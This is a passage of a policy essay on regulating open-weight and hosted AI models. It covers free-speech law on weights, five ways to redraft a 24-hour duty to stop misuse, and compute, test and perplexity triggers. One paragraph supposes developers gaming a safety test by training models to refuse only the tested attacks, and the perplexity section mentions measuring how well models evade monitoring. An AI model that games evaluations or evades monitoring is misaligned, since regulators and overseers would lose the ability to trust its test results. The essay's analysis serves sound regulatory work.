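Courts have not decided whether weights are speech. They have considered computer code, most famously in the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let a student named Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning.

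In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. Even an expert can't read billions of numbers and understand them, and people mainly use them to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. A Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the file itself, but banning the file also affects what people can write and read with it.

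A licence for a hosted service looks more like ordinary business regulation. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court. He adds that a ban on a free model file under the president's emergency economic powers would face a separate obstacle because the statute exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

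The difference may be smaller than this suggests. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group TechFreedom, extends the free-speech argument to AI output, which would also protect hosted services. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support restricting dangerous models and think weights are probably not protected, but they advise lawmakers to prepare for courts to disagree. In their analysis, requiring a licence for API access would then raise the same problem as requiring one for open release. Either licence would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

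The legal risk also depends on what the test checks. If testers check whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, a court might decide that the law targets particular speech. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. Mark and Scher think preventing such weapons could count as a compelling interest. They expect courts to be more lenient if the test concerns what the software does, so a test of whether a model can break into networks might be easier to defend.

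Mark and Scher also recount a 1979 case that resembles the problem of published weights. A court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court ruled on the ban. A developer whose weights had already leaked could similarly argue that a licence no longer served any purpose.

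If a court struck down a law's licence requirement for downloads but upheld it for hosted services, the law would treat both alike on paper but apply only to hosted releases, which a developer can reverse. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any system for licensing weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress could give hosts the same protections. Whether it planned to host its model or release it for download, a small developer with no lawyers might benefit most from a deadline for the regulator's decision.

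## How could a rule treat like risks alike?

The clause requiring a developer to stop a dangerous use within 24 hours applied to every developer, but in effect it banned publishing the weights of any model with a dangerous use. Legislators could redraft it in at least five ways. The table applies each to the earlier example, in which a criminal group uses a model to break into hospital networks and the police tell the developer on Monday morning. The group is breaking the law in every version, so the table shows who else has to act.

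| Method | Redrafted clause | Who must act | What nobody has to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that follow control | "Anyone who learns of a dangerous use and can stop it must do so within 24 hours." | The host, or an agent's deployer | Attacks using a downloaded copy |
| Value-chain neutrality | "One company must plan for dangerous uses before release. Afterwards, everyone who supplies or uses the model must share what others need to stop one, within 24 hours." | The lead company, then everyone in the chain | Attacks that nobody in the chain can stop |
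| General statute, specific guidance | "Anyone who supplies or runs a model must take reasonable steps to stop dangerous uses promptly." Guidance sets 24 hours for hosts. | Everyone in general terms; hosts by a fixed deadline | In practice, dangers that the guidance doesn't yet cover |
| Two ways to comply | "A developer must show that dangerous uses of its model will do little harm. It is presumed to have shown this if it can stop any such use within 24 hours." | The developer | Harm in the first 24 hours, or harm that the developer's evidence failed to predict |
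| Different rules for each form | "A host must stop a dangerous use within 24 hours. A developer may publish weights only if the model passes an independent test. An agent's deployer must be able to halt it within five minutes." | Each under its own rule | Misuse of a published model that passed the test by mistake |

### Duties that follow control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) works out what Slater's principle of matching duties to knowledge and control would mean for open weights. Buytaert founded the open-source web software Drupal and firmly supports open-weight models. He would make developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Download sites would be responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Companies that build products would be responsible for what their systems are permitted to do, and users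 would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

He compares this to road safety, where each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and bars need a licence they can lose.

The method works best for agents, because the law can give both the user and the host useful duties that they are able to carry out. If the furniture workshop's purchasing agent starts paying fake invoices, the workshop can cancel the card and the host can warn its other customers.

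Control also comes in degrees. Drupal can't make website owners install a security fix, but it can keep a flaw private until the fix is ready, which gives them a fair chance to protect themselves. Similarly, an open-weight developer can still warn users and take down its own download page after publication. The law can match duties to the degree of control. Slater points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for certain "open-source software stewards".

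### Can a developer escape by giving up control?

Suppose a developer spends €2 million a year monitoring its hosted model and responding to reports of misuse. If it publishes the weights and closes its API, a control-based clause no longer requires that spending. The developer saves €2 million a year, even though the model is just as capable and fewer people can stop its misuse. Few developers would publish for this reason alone, because they would lose their API revenue, but the law would still give them a financial reason to make the model harder to control.

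If the duty starts only when a company learns of a dangerous use, a host could similarly escape it by keeping no logs. Legislators can fix this fairly easily by requiring logs, or by covering uses the company should have known about. Publication is harder to deal with because it is often the developer's whole purpose and may have large benefits.

The best reply is that the developer controls the decision to publish. Buytaert accepts this for the most dangerous models, because he thinks it might be too late for anyone to control them once the developer has published the weights. One of his own examples supports the point. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. The bar can't control the customer's drive home, but it did control whether to serve another drink. A developer knows much less about the people who download its model,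 so the comparison works best for dangers that the developer could have found by testing the model.

The redrafted clause therefore needs a second sentence, such as "A developer may not give up the ability to stop dangerous uses unless it has good evidence that the model cannot cause catastrophic harm." This is fairly neutral, because it would also apply to a company that sold its secret weights to a customer. But for downloads, the rule would depend almost entirely on one prediction, made before anyone has used the model.

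The burden of proof also matters. My wording deliberately places it on developers, whereas Buytaert would place it on the government. He would block a release only if there was clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with tools people can already get, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could publish under his rule but not under mine.

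Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. But Buytaert's rule doesn't require waiting for harm, because a good test could provide the evidence in advance. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached the catastrophic level, but he thought one eventually would. Because publishing weights is irreversible, it seems reasonable to put the burden on developers whose models are near that level, though it would be excessive for the many models that are nowhere near it.

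### Sharing duties along the value chain

Meyers and colleagues would assign duties differently before and after release. Before release, one company should have the main responsibility, so that five companies don't all carry out the same checks. After release, everyone in the chain should have to make sure the others have the information they need to comply with the law and deal with incidents, because harm may come from an unexpected source and fixed roles can encourage companies to blame each other.

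In the hospital case, a cloud company might know which account the attackers used, the developer might recognise the technique, and the operator of a download site might know that somebody had uploaded a version of the model with its safeguards removed. A duty to share this information would cover not only developers but also download sites and cloud companies, which the AI Act largely overlooks.

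This method is most useful when somebody can act on the information. In the earlier case of bad advice about drug doses, one hospital's report could protect every other hospital that uses the model. The method helps less against a criminal running a private copy, because the attack would continue even if everybody shared everything they knew. The hospital under attack may never have bought or used the model, which would put it outside the value chain.

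Meyers and colleagues propose a wider database of AI incidents, which would partly address this. Software security already has a shared system for identifying known flaws, and American aviation has one for safety reports. An AI database could warn hospitals about a new kind of attack even if they used no AI themselves. It would need to delay publishing some details until people had time to fix the problem, because attackers could learn from it too.

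Companies may be reluctant to take part because a cloud company can be both a developer's supplier and its competitor, so a report about a failure could reveal trade secrets. Meyers and colleagues want clear guidance on what companies can share without breaking competition law. They also note that the AI Act's current provisions don't specify what happens to a company that fails to give others the information they need. Without a penalty, each company can easily leave a shared duty to the others.

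### A general statute with specific guidance

Koops recommends legislation on several levels, combining abstract and concrete rules that are reviewed periodically. The statute in the table would require "reasonable steps", and the regulator would issue guidance on what is reasonable for a host, an open-weight developer or someone deploying an agent.

Rules set by a regulator suit details that change quickly. Five minutes might be a sensible limit for halting an agent this year and far too long next year. The regulator could change the number without asking the legislature to amend the statute, and companies would still know what to do in the meantime.

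The main danger is that the guidance becomes the law in practice. Meyers and colleagues observe that the Commission's guidelines defining an AI system are less technologically neutral than the AI Act itself. A company that reads only the Act might think it can choose any method, then find that the guidance describes only one.

To guard against missed revisions, each piece of guidance could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it and explained how it affects hosted models, downloads and agents. But if the regulator was late, companies could be left with only the words "reasonable steps".

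### Two ways to comply

A law can also offer a choice between a functional test and a fixed set of steps that guarantees compliance. The EU's electronic signature law did something similar with its two tiers. Under an AI law of this kind, a developer could either provide evidence that its model would do little harm or show that it could stop any dangerous use within 24 hours.

This works well when the two routes suit different products. A company hosting a powerful model would probably choose the 24-hour route, while the developer of the cassava-disease model could have it independently tested and then publish the weights. A new kind of safeguard could also qualify under the functional test before regulators had written rules for it.

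But if only hosts can use the certain route, it has the same problem as the presumption of reasonable care discussed earlier. Legislators could reduce this problem by adding a certain route for open weights too. For example, the law could presume that a model is safe to publish if a public body tests it with its safeguards removed and finds that it can't complete any of a set of attacks.

A fixed deadline can also be too generous, because it gives a company certainty partly by ensuring that harm before the deadline doesn't count against it. A host that learns of the attacks on Monday morning and stops them on Tuesday morning has complied, even if several hospitals lost the use of their computers on Monday afternoon.

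### Different rules for each form of release

Legislators could give up neutral wording and write separate rules for hosted models, downloads and agents. The differences would be open to debate, and "withdraw the model" could be defined one way for a host and another way for a developer whose weights are on thousands of computers.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers based on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science might be available only to vetted researchers, as some medical databases are. Other people could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

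The tier for vetted researchers is riskier than it may seem, because the chance of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. With 50 copies, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 1,000 copies, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After a leak, anyone could pass the model on, so the vetting would no longer matter. A sandbox avoids this mainly because it is a form of hosting, which lets researchers use the model without receiving a copy.

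*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes treating open weights differently to encourage them. Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Under the paper's proposal, laboratories that claimed this protection would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

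The proposal's condition about evaluations makes it compatible with a safety test, and its schedule would help businesses plan around future models. But it would bind only laboratories that wanted the protection, so a Chinese developer could ignore it, as could an American one that feared distillation more than antitrust law. A laboratory might also meet its schedule with weak models unless the law defined "capable". The proposal is better understood as a way to get more open models than as a complete set of safety rules.

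Rules for each form also need to cover models that take more than one form, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot first hosted and then published. The law could apply each rule to an act, such as publishing weights, running a model for others or letting an agent make payments, instead of permanently labelling models "open" or "hosted". One company could then have several duties at once.

### Do rules based on results work?

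Advice on neutral drafting often tells legislators to require results and leave the method open. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compare rules that require a technology (design standards) or a result (performance standards) with rules that require a company to plan how it will manage a risk. Requiring a plan may work better when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all.

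That describes dangerous AI fairly well. A regulator can check whether a host closed an account within 24 hours, but it can't easily measure how many attacks a model will cause after release. This is an argument for laws like California's, which make large developers write and follow their own plans. But a company can have a thorough plan and still make a bad decision.

Rules that require a measurable result can also fail because companies aim for the measurement instead of the result. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compare two diesel engine scandals. The law named no engine technology, but in practice it required a good test score. Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested for emissions and reduced pollution until the test ended. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines used electronic controls that performed well in the official test but allowed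 more pollution on the highway.

An AI developer could game a government test by training a model to refuse the exact attacks in the test. Regulators can make this harder by changing the tasks, keeping them secret and testing the model with its safeguards removed. They should also compare the results with what happens after release, as emissions inspectors can by measuring cars on the road.

### When should the duties apply?

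Under any of the five methods, the law needs a trigger to decide which models get closer scrutiny. Without one, a model that diagnoses leaf disease may need the same scrutiny as one that can hack into hospitals. The AI Act's trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability, partly because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains.

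Testing a model's abilities is more direct, but as scores rise, general tests can stop separating the best models from the rest. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. A 2023 law covering models that scored at least 85% would have picked out the best ones at first, but would soon have covered many ordinary ones.

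A test for a particular danger still works when several models do equally well on it. If the law covers models that can shut down a typical hospital's network, it should cover every model that can do so. The regulator would still need to update the simulated hospital in the test as real hospitals improved their defences.

These tests take longer than counting compute, and a developer may want to know before training ends whether the law will apply, so a simple number is attractive.

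### Could perplexity be the trigger?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as such a number. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

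Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to n tokens, then:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5%. Its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

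OpenAI measures this loss on its own private code, after a model's main training on text (pretraining) but before later stages. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By the formula above, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across that range, so a small difference in the limit regulators set could matter a great deal.

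Pachocki proposes that laboratories not cross a first limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. This stage can greatly improve a model's ability to write code or solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, including scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

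| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which was more capable on this index. Kaplan also argues that developers could change their models' scores by adjusting the training or the test format. If a law limited only pretraining, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

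Comparing companies would also be difficult, because each measures loss on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes similar criticisms but still finds the measure useful. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would therefore have missed most of the earlier progress but might have caught the later improvement.

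Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it before releasing either an open or a hosted model, but it would miss abilities that a developer adds later through distillation. The proposed monitoring condition could also favour hosts, because only a host could meet it if it requires somebody to be monitoring every copy. If it requires only that researchers have a reliable way to monitor a model, an open-weight developer could meet it by publishing that method with the weights.

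Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, which would make it harder for a company to choose a test that makes its models look good.

A law could use a number only to decide which models to examine. Developers would report a model's training compute or loss, and any model that crossed a set level would be tested for particular dangers. The results would determine which duties applied. Meyers and colleagues think a regulator could manage this closer assessment because few companies develop models at that level. By contrast, the EU needs simple thresholds for company mergers because it has to sort through so many.

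The regulator would also need the power to test models below the level, such as small ones built for hacking. But it would have to hear about such a model before it was published, and a small informal group might not tell anyone.
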